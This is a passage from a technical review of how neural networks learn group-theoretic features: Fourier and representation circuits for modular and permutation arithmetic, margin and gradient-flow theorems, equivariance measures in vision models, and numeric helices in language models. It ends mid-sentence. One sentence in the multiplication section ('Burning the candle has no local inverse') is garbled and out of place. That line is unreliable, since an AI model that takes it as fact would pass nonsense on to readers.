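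The ρ-sets may also explain why the two four-dimensional representations of the permutations of five objects are not equally common. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors in the ρ-set. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, giving 25 and 100 pairs. Wu and colleagues report that, across all the representations, networks in Chughtai and colleagues' experiments learned those with smaller ρ-sets more often.

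### Guarantees of accuracy as a test

Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53, where coset circuits are impossible because 53 is prime. Every intervention still had an effect in the same direction as in the original experiments. Reversing the sign of L reduced accuracy from 99.55% to 0%, and using absolute values reduced the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045.

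In the ρ-set circuit, replacing ReLU with the absolute value doubles every score. This is because ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, and the x/2 terms cancel when summed over all the neurons, since the corners of the ρ-set add up to zero. The doubling explains why the replacement lowers the loss of a network that already gives the right answers. Passing the interventions was weak evidence for the coset explanation, although failing them could have counted against it.

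For a stricter test, Wu and colleagues wrote programs that turn an explanation into a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Each program works as follows:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the trained network.
2. Calculate the idealised network's margin, which is the amount by which the right answer outscores the best wrong one.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
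4. Count the input pairs for which the margin exceeds this limit.

The real network must be right on those pairs. A false explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it exceed the true accuracy. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations also gives the accuracy, without any explanation, so a useful explanation should make the calculation faster. The ρ-set explanation does so partly because the idealised margin is the same for every pair, so it only has to be calculated for one.

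They applied the programs to 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects:

| Method | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| run every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| coset explanation | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-set explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee for ρ-sets was at least 95% for 45% of the networks and zero for about half, a split that the mean obscures. In many of the failures, the vector p varied from neuron to neuron or some pairs of corners were missing. Networks with a varying p also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution. But all 100 networks used single irreducible representations and concentrated on cosets, so these two properties are not enough to explain how a network gets its answers.

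A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset explanation, because the explanation does not specify the numbers tⱼ or the exact output weights. The program therefore has to assume unfavourable values, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence because it proves, for the actual weights, that the ρ-set description is accurate enough to account for the network's answers, though another description might do equally well.

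### Multiplication without inverses

All of these explanations use the inverse of each candidate answer or input, but some numbers have no inverse under multiplication modulo a composite number. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 are both 12, so no operation can undo multiplication by 3. The numbers therefore form a monoid under multiplication, not a group.

Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. They propose that it uses groups inside the monoid formed by the integers modulo 165 under multiplication. Each group contains the numbers that share the same greatest common divisor with the modulus. Modulo 15, for example, the numbers whose greatest common divisor with 15 is 3 are 3, 6, 9 and 12. Multiplying any of them by 6 leaves it unchanged, so 6 is the group's identity. Each member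 also has an inverse within the group. The inverse of 12 is 3, because 12 × 3 = 36, which is 6 modulo 15.

In their proposed algorithm, the network first identifies the class of the product and then scores the candidates within that class, using local inverses in place of ordinary ones. The powers of 3 run through the class in the order 3, 9, 12, 6, so we can place them on a circle at 90, 180, 270 and 0 degrees. To score the candidates for 4 × 3, multiply 12 by each candidate's local inverse and take the cosine of the result's angle:

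| Candidate | Local inverse | 12 × local inverse, modulo 15 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | −1 |

The numbers modulo 165 fall into eight classes of this kind, and the largest contains the 80 numbers that have ordinary inverses. Chen and colleagues found that a few frequencies explained 94% to 99% of the variance in the embeddings of each of the five largest classes. For the largest, eight of 79 frequencies explained 97%. One attention head followed the boundaries between classes, while the other three showed finer patterns within them. Waves based on local inverses explained 71% to 99% of the variance in the output scores.

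The highest of those figures, 99.4%, is for a class with only two members, where a good fit is easy to get. The lowest, 71.2%, is for the 80 invertible numbers. The comparison also covers only candidates in the correct class, so it does not test how the network determines the class. Chen and colleagues describe all of their evidence as correlational. Unlike Nanda and colleagues, who studied addition, they did not remove the proposed features to test whether the network depends on them. They also left the neurons' role in the calculation to future work.

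Higgins and colleagues' definition cannot cover this task because multiplication by 3 has no inverse modulo 165, so it cannot be part of a group action. Restricting the definition to the 80 invertible multipliers would leave out the other 85. However, separate factors do not require inverses. A number modulo 165 is determined by its remainders modulo 3, 5 and 11, and multiplication acts on each remainder separately. The number's class shows which remainders are zero. A code with one part for each remainder would be disentangled in the broader sense of Dean and colleagues, who allow any algebra of actions. The network shows some signs of such a code. In one neuron that Chen and colleagues examined, the responses to numbers divisible only by 3 and to those divisible only by 5 had the same frequencies for their shared factor, which corresponds to the remainder modulo 11.

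Every class has a local group only because no prime divides 165 twice. Modulo 4, 2 is in a class by itself, but 2 × 2 is 0, which is in another class, so 2 has no local identity or inverse. Burning the candle has no local inverse for the same reason. Chen and colleagues did not study moduli with a repeated prime factor, so their results do not show how a network would represent changes that have no local inverse.

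## Theorems on why training produces Fourier features

Reverse-engineering shows that networks trained on group arithmetic use waves and matrix representations, but not why training leads there from random starting weights. Several theorems address this for a simplified network. It has one hidden layer, receives its two inputs as one-hot vectors, and squares each neuron's total instead of replacing negative totals with zero. For inputs a and b, each neuron adds

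(L(a) + R(b))² · w(c)

to the score of every candidate answer c. L, R and w are lists of weights with one number per group element.

Squaring is not the only activation function that works. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes a ReLU network trained to add modulo 23, in which the ReLU was then replaced with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squares, fourth powers or absolute values, but fell to about 4%, the level of guessing, with x or x³. The network apparently needs the part of the function that has the same value at x and −x.

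### The widest margin

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked which weights separate right answers from wrong ones most clearly. The margin for one sum is the score of the right answer minus the score of the best wrong one, and the network's margin is the smallest of these over all sums. Doubling every weight multiplies all the scores by eight, so margins should only be compared between weights of the same total size. An earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues shows that if training penalises large weights only very slightly, the weights that minimise its objective have nearly the widest possible margin for their size.

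The proof starts by replacing the smallest margin with the average over all sums, and the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer with the average score of the wrong answers. Neither replacement can lower the result, so the highest possible average is an upper limit on the margin. The average also adds up one term per neuron, so the best neuron can be found on its own.

Expanding the square gives L(a)² + R(b)² + 2L(a)R(b). On average, the first two terms raise right and wrong answers equally, so they cancel. What remains depends on

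Σ L(a) R(b) w(a + b), summed over all a and b.

The Fourier transform turns this into a sum over frequencies, Σ L̂(k)R̂(k)ŵ(−k), where L̂(k) is the weight of frequency k in the list L. No term mixes two frequencies. (Frequency 0 drops out when one subtracts the wrong answers.)

Suppose now that the squared weights in each list can add up to at most 1. The phases match when the phase of w is the sum of the phases of L and R. If all three lists use the same single frequency with matching phases, the sum is 1. If they split their weight equally between two frequencies, every weight is 0.707 and the sum is only 2 × 0.707³, or 0.707. Using one frequency gives a larger sum because the limit applies to squared weights, while each term is a product of three weights.

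To finish the proof, Morwani and colleagues combine 4(p − 1) such neurons, for addition modulo a prime p, into a network where every sum has the same margin and all wrong answers tie. The averages then equal the quantities they replaced, so this network reaches the upper limit. Any other network with the widest margin must also reach it, so it can contain only single-frequency neurons. It must also use every frequency. In the earlier table for 3 + 6 modulo 7, for example, the wrong answers tied only after all three frequencies had contributed.

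The proof measures the size of the weights by adding up the cubed lengths of each neuron's weights. Scores also grow with the cube of the weights, so one large neuron and several smaller copies of it produce the same scores when their total size is the same. With the usual sum of squares, the average would be highest for a single large neuron. That network would be useless because its output is always the same list w multiplied by a positive number, so it nearly always gives the same answer.

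For groups whose irreducible representations all consist of real matrices, the corresponding result is that each neuron in the widest-margin network uses only one irreducible representation. The network as a whole uses all of them except the trivial one, provided that a weighted sum of traces is negative for every group element other than the identity. The sum covers the nontrivial representations, and each trace has weight d^1.5, where d is the dimension of its representation. For permutations of three objects, the sum is −1 for a swap and 1 − 2.83 = −1.83 for a cycle of all three. The condition holds for permutations of up to five objects. For groups where it fails, the network may use only some of the representations.

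The prediction that every frequency appears fits McCracken and colleagues' networks, which had one hidden layer and no trainable embedding and used nearly all the frequencies. It fits Nanda and colleagues' transformer much less well, since that network used five out of 56. Chughtai and colleagues' network for permutations of five objects used two of the six non-trivial representations, but it had 128 neurons and the theorem requires at least 1,190. The theorem also gives no exact result for ReLU networks. In Morwani and colleagues' experiments, the strongest frequency held almost all of a neuron's input power with squaring and their special measure of size, but about 90% with ReLU and the usual measure.

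### Weights of an invariant network

According to He and colleagues, the 2024 paper *Harmonics of Learning* by Marchetti, Hillar, Kragic and Sanborn shows that invariance under a finite group can force a network's weights to recover the group's Fourier transform.

A small example makes the connection plausible, though it is not the proof. Suppose that a neuron takes twelve numbers arranged around a clock, multiplies them by complex weights and outputs the absolute value of the sum. Suppose also that shifting the input by an hour never changes the output. The original weights and the shifted weights then give sums with the same absolute value for every input. Two linear functions can do this only if one is λ times the other, where λ is a constant of absolute value 1. Each weight is therefore λ times its neighbour all the way round the clock, so the weights are one of the clock's twelve characters,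 up to an overall factor.

This argument assumes an invariant neuron and does not explain how training would produce one. It also applies to addition only indirectly, because an addition network's answer should change when one input changes but stay the same when a rises by as much as b falls.

### How one frequency outgrows the others

A margin theorem describes the best weights, but gradient descent might never reach them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* analyzes how the weights change during training. Its network uses the same list for both inputs (L = R) and starts with very small weights, so the scores are initially close to zero and all answers are about equally probable. The loss is then approximately a constant minus the average margin from the previous proof. That average has a separate term for each neuron and frequency, so each frequency in each neuron grows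 independently at first.

Let α be the size of a frequency in the input weights and β its size in the output weights. Let D be the misalignment, which is twice the input phase minus the output phase. For addition modulo p, the weights approximately follow

α′ = 2p αβ cos D,
β′ = p α² cos D,
D′ = −p(4β − α²/β) sin D,

where a prime marks the rate of change. From equal starting sizes, the bracket in the last line stays positive and D moves towards zero. Sizes grow fastest when D is zero, and larger sizes speed up the alignment in turn.

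A small initial lead therefore becomes large. Once the phases agree and the ratio of α to β is fixed, the equations reduce, in suitable units, to x′ = x². A frequency that starts at 1 reaches 10 after 0.9 units of time, while one that starts at 0.8 reaches only 2.9, so the lead grows from 25% to 250%. The paper calls this a lottery because the random starting weights determine the winner. In experiments, winning frequencies tended to start with larger sizes and smaller misalignments.

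The main theorems assume that each neuron starts with only one frequency, which avoids most of the competition between frequencies. They show that the other frequencies stay negligible during the early stage, while the phases align. A corollary covers neurons that start with several frequencies and shows that the one with the smallest misalignment becomes dominant.

The paper also explains how neurons with different phases together produce a correct answer. If the network has equally many neurons at each frequency and their phases balance, most of the unwanted terms cancel. The right answer then gets a boost of two units, and the numbers equal to twice each input get one unit each. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the right answer is 2, and the smaller boosts go to 6 (twice 3) and 5 (twice 6, less 7). These false peaks come from a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs, a − b, much like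 the one that weakened the Pizza algorithm.

All of this concerns training on every possible sum. To study delayed generalisation, the researchers trained on 75% of the sums modulo 23 with weight decay, and describe three stages:

1. The network fits the training sums. Every frequency in a neuron grows, but at different rates, which leaves a wave with errors.
2. The strongest frequency keeps growing while weight decay removes the others, and the test loss drops sharply.
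3. After about 10,000 steps weight decay dominates, and the test accuracy slowly approaches 100%.

During the first stage, the network began by learning the training sums whose mirror image was also in the training set, such as 3 + 5 when the set also contained 5 + 3. Its accuracy on the remaining training sums dropped to zero before recovering. The paper reports these stages as observations and does not derive them from a theorem.

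### An energy for every finite group

He and colleagues extended the analysis to any finite group. They keep each list of weights at length 1 and hold the overall scale of the scores fixed at a small value, so that only the directions of the lists change. The approximate loss is then a constant minus a positive multiple of the total of one energy per neuron,

Ω = Σ d tr(ŵ(ρ)* R̂(ρ) L̂(ρ)).

The sum runs over the non-trivial irreducible representations ρ, and d is the dimension of ρ. The Fourier coefficients L̂(ρ), R̂(ρ) and ŵ(ρ) are now d × d matrices, and the star means the conjugate transpose. For a cyclic group, each matrix is a single number, and the energy is the sum over frequencies from the margin proof. Training follows the direction that increases this energy fastest while keeping the lengths fixed.

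The simplest case is a neuron with aligned phases and equal sizes in all three lists. If xₖ is the size of frequency k, then in suitable units

Ω = Σ xₖ³ and xₖ′ = xₖ(xₖ − Ω), with Σ xₖ² = 1.

A frequency grows when its size exceeds the energy and shrinks when its size is below it. If two frequencies both have size 0.707, the energy is also 0.707, so neither changes. If their sizes are 0.8 and 0.6, the energy is 0.728, so the first grows and the second shrinks until only the first remains. The equal split is a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the energy curves upwards in some direction.

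For a general group, the proof sorts every point where the flow could stop into five classes:

| Energy | Active representations | Why a random start does not end there |
|---|---|---|
| negative | any | the three lists would need exactly matching sizes at the start |
| zero | only the trivial one | the same |
| zero | at least one non-trivial | saddle point |
| positive | total rank of two or more | saddle point |
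| positive | one non-trivial, with rank one | training ends here |

A representation and its complex conjugate count as one in this table, because real weights always use both.

The first row follows from a short calculation. If x and y are the sizes of a frequency in two of the lists, the push from the loss increases x² and y² equally, and keeping the lengths fixed multiplies the difference x² − y² by a factor that grows whenever the energy is negative. If the energy stayed negative, any initial difference would grow without limit, which is impossible because the lists have length 1. The energy can therefore stay negative only if x² and y² start exactly equal, which has probability zero when the initial weights are random.

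He and colleagues adapt a known result about gradient descent to show that a random start has probability zero of ending at a saddle point. Near a saddle, the starting points from which the flow stays close and converges to it lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, so they have no volume, just as a line has no area. Following the flow backwards from this surface cannot create volume, and a countable number of these pieces covers every start that ends at a saddle. The result doesn't rule out spending a long time near one.

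The remaining neuron has one irreducible representation and coefficients of rank one. A 4 × 4 coefficient of rank one is the product of a column of four numbers and a row of four, so the input weights need two vectors instead of sixteen separate numbers. These weights have the form L(a) = u·ρ(a)p, or its real part if the representation is complex. Wu and colleagues found weights of this form in trained ReLU networks. Their circuit also satisfies the theorem's alignment condition that ŵ is a positive multiple of R̂L̂, with similar relations for the other two coefficients. However, their circuit requires vectors from a ρ-set, and the theorem doesn't.

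The energy does not predict which representation a neuron will learn. Low-dimensional representations can reach higher energies, yet in experiments on permutations of four objects, neurons learned higher-dimensional ones more often. He and colleagues attribute this to the random starting weights. A d-dimensional representation accounts for d² of their coordinates, so its coefficient tends to start larger.

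They tested the theorem on a non-commutative group with 21 elements, which has both three-dimensional representations and representations that differ from their conjugates. Each of the 20 neurons shown converged to one representation and its conjugate. The ratio of the coefficients' second-largest singular value to their largest fell towards zero, as it must if they approach rank one. The network reached perfect accuracy.

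### From the approximate loss to correct answers

The convergence theorem holds for the approximate loss, which assumes small scores. He et al. prove that training on the real loss stays close to the approximate path for any fixed period if the scale is small enough. But their bound on the difference grows exponentially with time, and the theorem describes what happens as time goes to infinity, so these results do not prove that the real loss leads to the same endpoint.

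Single representations also don't guarantee right answers. In a second stage of training, the directions stay fixed while a shared scale grows roughly as the logarithm of time. This growth drives the loss to zero if a sufficiently wide network already scores the right answer highest for every pair. He and colleagues prove this condition only for commutative groups in which only the trivial character equals its own complex conjugate.

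The 12-hour clock is not such a group, because frequency 6 takes only the values 1 and −1. The formula with two boosts would fail there on 3 + 9. The right answer, 0, gets two units, but 6 also gets two, one because it is double 3 and one because it is double 9, so the two answers tie. This tie can't happen with an odd modulus, because two different numbers never have the same double. For non-commutative groups, the evidence that the network gets every answer right is experimental.

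The proof also assumes training on the complete composition table, which leaves no unseen pairs to generalise to. He and colleagues leave the delayed generalisation of networks trained on part of the table as an open problem. The equations also do not cover attention, trainable embeddings or further hidden layers, which the networks in the two previous sections often had.

### Features that change while the loss is flat

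In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) asked whether the hidden features of a network trained on only some of the sums can improve while its training loss stays nearly constant at a positive value. The loss depends on confidence as well as correctness, so it can remain substantial even when the network gets every training sum right.

Their measure of the features is the Fourier fraction. It takes the variation of the hidden neurons over all pairs (a, b) and gives the share that depends only on a + b. If every neuron's response were a function of the sum, the fraction would be 1. Even the widest-margin network falls well short of that. With α and β as the angles of the two inputs at a neuron's frequency,

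(cos α + cos β)² = 1 + ½ cos 2α + ½ cos 2β + cos(α + β) + cos(α − β).

The energy of a wave is proportional to the square of its coefficient, so the four waves contribute ¼, ¼, 1 and 1. Only cos(α + β) depends on the sum, and its share is 1/2.5, or 40%.

In the main experiment, 20 ReLU networks learned addition modulo 31 from 768 sums, with 193 held out. Before running these networks, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan chose to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. During that period, every network answered all the training sums correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8%. The Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12, and accuracy on the held-out sums rose from zero to between 92% and 98%. A new output layer, fitted to the hidden features using only the training sums, reached 90% accuracy on the held-out sums more than 3,000 updates before the network did. The hidden features could therefore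 support correct answers before the network's own output layer used them well.

This behaviour was partly due to an unusual training rule. Apart from weight decay, each update has a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights can keep moving when the loss hardly changes. The result also depended on the settings. In smaller sets of runs, networks with one hidden layer passed a stricter test, which combined several criteria, in nine of ten runs modulo 23, four of ten modulo 31 and none modulo 47, 61 or 101. A one-block transformer passed a similar test modulo 113, but only when a multiplier on its scores slowly decreased. Without that multiplier, the training loss fell by 7–10% as held-out accuracy rose.

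Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prove in two theorems that features can improve while the loss stays flat. The first applies to primes from 101 upwards and a specially chosen training set of almost half the sums. The loss stays within 0.0201 of its value for uniform guessing, while held-out accuracy rises from zero to 100% and the Fourier fraction rises by almost 0.1. The second theorem uses a random 80% of the sums and allows a loss arbitrarily close to zero, but only for sufficiently large primes. Both start from constructed weights, and the first needs more than 500,000 neurons even for modulus 101. They do not show that training from random weights ever reaches such a starting point. Their result, that this kind of hidden progress is possible, is weaker than the convergence theorem for complete tables.

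### The composition table in the training data

The margin and energy proofs use the group structure through the training labels. In Σ L(a)R(b)w(a + b), the index a + b is the correct label, and the sum separates into frequencies because the group operation determines that label. If the labels were random, the sum would generally not separate this way in any coordinates.

The network still has to find the order of the numbers, which its one-hot inputs do not reveal. If someone renamed the numbers at random, using the same new names for inputs and answers, training would proceed just as before, and the weights would form waves in the original order rather than the order of the new names. The answers contain enough information to recover the original order, and the theorems explain how gradient descent can extract it.

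Photographs come with no such table. A label such as "cat" does not give the result of combining two rotations, and a training set may contain no two pictures related by an exact rotation. Text sometimes contains a closer equivalent, such as the pattern Karkada and colleagues describe in how often pairs of months occur together. A table of these frequencies separates into waves for the same reason as the addition table, but its symmetry is an approximate regularity in what people write, and someone has to measure it.

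## Measurements on pretrained vision and language models

Researchers test whether the features of a network trained on photographs or text follow the algebra of a transformation by applying it to the input, for example by rotating an image, and comparing the activations before and after. Nobody knows in advance how the activations should respond, and the measures differ mainly in what they assume about this response.

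### Fitting a matrix

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, learned a linear map that predicts the features of a transformed picture from those of the original. They treated features that the map left almost unchanged as invariant, and found the layers at which convolutional networks become invariant to certain geometric changes. *Learning image representations tied to ego-motion* (2015) measures the error of such a fit relative to the size of the change:

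error(g) = average of ‖z(x) − M z(g·x)‖ / ‖z(x) − z(g·x)‖.

Here z(x) is the list of features for picture x, g is a camera movement, and M is a matrix fitted to undo the movement's effect on the features. An error of 0 means the matrix undoes the effect exactly, and an error of 1 means it does no better than leaving the features unchanged. The paper tests combined movements, such as up and to the right, as well as the single movements that occurred in training.

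A small error is convincing only on pictures left out of the fit. If the codes of the fitted pictures are linearly independent, as one-hot codes are, some matrix will map them to any targets. A large error is also ambiguous, because the features might follow a rule that no matrix can express. Matrices fitted separately to different transformations may not compose as the transformations do.

In *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) fit a single matrix M whose powers predict the effect of repeated quarter-turns, so that M²z(x) should match the features after a half-turn and M⁴z(x) should return the original features, z(x). On artificial images of simple shapes, the learned matrices explained more than 97% of the variance in the activations of three networks, including a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

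Erdogan and Lucic wanted to use these matrices to improve sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a few active features that people can hopefully interpret. An ordinary sparse autoencoder may need a separate feature for each orientation of the same shape. Theirs learns one feature for all orientations and uses M to account for the rotation. Classifiers identified shapes, positions and orientations better from these features than from those of ordinary sparse autoencoders, although the new features reconstructed the activations less accurately. Classifiers that used the network's own activations often did better still.

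### Assuming how the features move

For a continuous transformation such as rotation, one can measure the effect of a very small change instead. Suppose that gₜ rotates a picture by angle t, and that the features should respond by ρ(gₜ). The Lie derivative is the rate of change of

ρ(gₜ)⁻¹ f(gₜ·x)

at t = 0. If f is equivariant, the expression always equals f(x), so its rate of change is zero. The method can also attribute the error to individual layers. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* applies it to hundreds of pretrained vision models and finds that transformers can be more equivariant than convolutional networks after training, although their architecture does not favour it. Models that were more equivariant to shifts also tended to classify new pictures better. This is a correlation, so it does not show that equivariance caused the better accuracy.

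The method needs a formula for ρ, and for hidden layers researchers usually assume that the features either stay the same or rotate as an image would. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) tested several networks with exact equivariance built in, whose features also mix channels when the input image rotates. Under the usual assumptions, which leave out this mixing, the error measure did not identify any of the networks as equivariant.

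A simple filter has the same problem. Suppose a filter subtracts the brightness to the left of each pixel from the brightness to its right. Rotating the picture by a half-turn swaps left and right, so the output rotates with the picture and also changes sign. The filter is perfectly equivariant to half-turns, but a measure that accounts only for the rotation will give a large error.

### Scores without an assumed action

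In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) look for any linear relation between a layer's features before and after a transformation. They treat each position in the feature map as a variable and each combination of image and channel as an observation. After discarding directions with little variance, they pair directions from before and after the transformation so that the values in each pair correlate as strongly as possible. The average correlation is the equivariance score. The invariance score also requires the two directions in each pair to agree.

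They applied these scores to ResNet-18, a convolutional network that they had trained to classify small photographs. For slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled pictures, the equivariance score was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while the invariance score rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Both scores settled within the first ten passes through the training data. Training on transformed pictures raised the equivariance of the deeper layers from about 0.45 to 0.62 and also raised invariance, so the two can increase together. However, Schlesinger and colleagues found that the equivariance score drops for networks whose channels mix under rotation, even when the networks are exactly equivariant.

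Schlesinger and colleagues do not require the relation between the features of a picture and those of the rotated picture to be linear. If a layer is equivariant, each set of features determines the other, because the rotation can be undone. Normalised mutual information, which measures how completely two quantities determine each other, must then equal 1. They calculated it for all 65,536 black-and-white pictures with 4 × 4 pixels. It was 1 at every quarter-turn for a filter that treats all four directions alike. For a filter that compares left with right, it was about 0.2 after one quarter-turn and 1 after two. The test therefore detected the half-turn symmetry without anyone specifying that a half-turn changes the sign of this filter's features.

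A score of 1 is necessary but not sufficient for equivariance under any particular action on the features. If every possible image and transformation passes the test, images with the same features still share features after the same transformation, so some action must exist. However, every one-to-one encoder meets this standard. When Schlesinger and colleagues scrambled the labels of a filter's outputs, the score stayed at 1. The test also becomes useless for detailed features that almost never repeat, because even randomly paired features then appear to determine each other.

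Centred kernel alignment (CKA) can measure how consistently a real network's features respond to a transformation. It compares the similarities between pictures' features before the transformation with the similarities after it. The score is 1 if the transformation rotates or reflects the whole set of features. In experiments using this measure, training on transformed pictures usually made features respond more consistently.

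CKA can miss an exact action if the features are stretched. Suppose the twelve clock codes lie on an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. Shifts still act as matrices, but CKA between the original codes and the codes three hours later is 8/17, or about 0.47. A high score also does not show that different transformations compose correctly, because each score covers only one transformation.

### How transformers acquire symmetries

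The architecture of a transformer that receives a shape as a set of points does not guarantee that it will classify a rotated chair the same way as the original. The October 2026 study *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* trains small transformers on such shapes, with a limited number of transformed copies of each one, and measures how much the predicted class probabilities change when a new shape is transformed.

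The transformers needed few copies to learn invariance to changes that preserve angles, such as shifts, rotations and scaling. They needed many more for changes that distort angles, such as shears, and still did worse on them. On a standard set of household objects, invariance to combinations of shifts, rotations and scaling was also harder to learn than invariance to each separately.

This order roughly follows the number of quantities needed to specify a transformation: one for scaling, three for a rotation, six for a rotation with a shift, and twelve for a general linear map with a shift. Larger groups might need more examples, but this cannot easily explain the whole difference. On the study's artificial shapes, the transformers efficiently learned combinations of shift, rotation and scaling, which need seven quantities, but struggled with linear maps that preserve volume, which need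 eight.

The study also proposes a mechanism for rotations. The attention between two points x and y depends on the score xᵀBy, where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity, the score is a multiple of the dot product x·y, which stays the same when both points rotate. The network can tolerate some deviation from this, because attention depends only on differences between the scores in a row. In a transformer trained with 16 rotated copies of each object, the attention patterns for new objects hardly changed under rotation, as this mechanism predicts.

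Transformers trained only on small shifts, rotations or changes of scale remained largely invariant to larger ones, which is evidence that they learned something more general than the transformed examples they saw in training. The main experiments test invariance, and the paper treats equivariance as an extension that can reuse the same mechanisms. The networks had two blocks with one attention head each, so large pretrained models may work differently.

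### Hue in frozen vision networks

Sun searched for a group action in much more detail, using hue. Sun drew simple shapes in closely spaced hues and recorded the features of pretrained vision networks with fixed weights. The work is a single-author preprint from September 2026, and some of its experiments used only one random seed.

As the hue goes round the colour wheel, the features trace a closed loop, which Fourier analysis splits into waves of different frequencies. Frequencies 1 and 2 together accounted for 84–88% of the loop's energy for every shape. If hue changes act as matrices, each frequency has planes in which the features rotate. Different shapes used nearly the same planes for the first two frequencies, with a cosine of at least 0.96 between corresponding planes, an angle of at most about 16 degrees. The size of the rotation varied from shape to shape.

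The concentration of energy is fairly weak evidence by itself, since most smooth closed loops consist mainly of low frequencies. The shared planes are more informative, because they suggest that one rotation rule could work for many shapes. But neither result shows that the networks learned the rule. Under the same protocol, an untrained network scored 0.976 for preserving this structure, and a trained one 0.868. Phase matched almost perfectly between shapes in the pixels themselves, and the match declined from 0.971 in early layers of a trained network to 0.906 in late ones. Sun concludes that the structure comes largely from the pictures and the architecture, and that training selects and reorganises it.

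Some hues also cannot be told apart, as the algebra predicts. A feature containing only frequency 2 has the same value for opposite hues, like hours six apart on the clock. Grey has no hue, so changing the hue leaves it unchanged, and the loops shrink as colours approach grey.

### Changing the hue inside the network

A shared structure would be useful if it let someone recolour an object by editing its features. Sun tested this by applying an operator to the features of a picture and letting the rest of the network process the result. The score is

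T = 1 − (error with the edit) / (error without an edit),

where each error is the distance from what the network computes for the picture that really has the new hue. A score of 1 is a perfect edit, 0 is no better than doing nothing, and a harmful edit scores below zero.

On photographs, a single matrix worked moderately well in early layers and poorly in late ones. Its score for hue changes fell from 0.60 to 0.10 in ResNet-50 and from 0.71 to 0.15 in ConvNeXt-T, two convolutional networks. Sun cautions that the drop shows only that one fixed matrix accounts for less of what deep layers do, not that these layers represent fewer transformations.

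The result also depends on whether the starting hue is fixed. Operators based on three or four frequencies predicted a shape's features at other hues from one fixed hue, with a relative squared error of 0.17–0.40%. When the starting hue varied, the best global operator did worse than leaving the features unchanged at all five places tested. An operator that first estimated the current hue and then used a separate rule for each 40-degree section of the colour wheel did 1.6 to 16 times better than leaving them unchanged. This operator can be used to edit the features, but it isn't a group representation, which requires a single matrix for each transformation.

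Sun then compared different routes to the same 90-degree change of hue, in an early stage of an ordinary convolutional network:

| Route | Score of linear operator | Score of convolutional operator |
|---|---|---|
| one operator fitted to 90° | 0.285 | 0.511 |
| 45° twice | 0.237 | 0.472 |
| 30°, then 60° | 0.249 | 0.488 |
| 60°, then 30° | 0.245 | 0.484 |
| 22.5° four times | 0.253 | 0.451 |
| 22.5° once | 0.131 | 0.207 |

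Splitting the change into steps lowers the score only slightly, and the order of the steps hardly matters. Blurring, which cannot be undone, composed less well. The convolutional operator scored 0.76 when fitted to the whole blur and 0.48 when it reached the same blur in eight steps.

The measurements in the table test only the fitted operators, and even the better direct fit removed only about half of the error. Operators can also agree across routes without being accurate, since an operator that leaves every input unchanged composes perfectly. In Sun's tests, the linear operators were the most consistent across routes but the worst at reproducing the real change.

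An evaluation based only on the geometry of the features can give the best score to an operator that destroys the network's behaviour. Sun compared operators fitted to the data with a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves all lengths and angles but has nothing to do with hue. On a measure that projects the edit onto the true change in the features, the random matrix had the best score at 15 of 42 places in the networks, yet its score T was negative at all 42. When Sun used the random matrix to edit the features of an object detector, the resulting output had no agreement with the detector's output for the recoloured picture (an F1 score of 0), while a fitted operator reached 0.965 out of 1.

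Sun also built a small code of six numbers in which hue changes act as fixed rotations at frequencies 1 and 2. A trained encoder mapped the network's features into this code and recovered the hue of new shapes with a median error of 3.4 degrees. For strongly coloured regions of real photographs, the error was 8 degrees, modestly better than the 10 degrees for a code without this circular structure.

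### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three language models with six to eight billion parameters on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

In GPT-J, the activations for whole numbers varied with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and there was also a direction along which they increased steadily. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined these patterns, together with a period of 100, into one formula. The activation for the number a is approximately C·B(a), where C is a fitted matrix and

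B(a) = (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

With one period, this is an ordinary helix, which goes around a circle while moving along a line. With four periods, it goes around four circles at once while moving along a single line.

Adding 1 to a rotates each circle by a fixed angle, as on the clock. For example, 27 is at 252 degrees on the circle with period 10, and 36 is at 216 degrees. The angles add up to 468 degrees, which is the same as 108 degrees, the position of 3. This is the last digit of 63. On the line, adding 1 is a shift, but a matrix can perform it if the code also includes a constant:

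(a, 1) → (a + 1, 1), with matrix rows (1, 1) and (0, 1).

Addition on the helix therefore follows a simple linear rule, but only approximately and only for numbers in the range that the formula fits. The helix differs from a clock because it also includes a line. Adding 100 returns every circle to its starting point but moves the number further along the line.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching:

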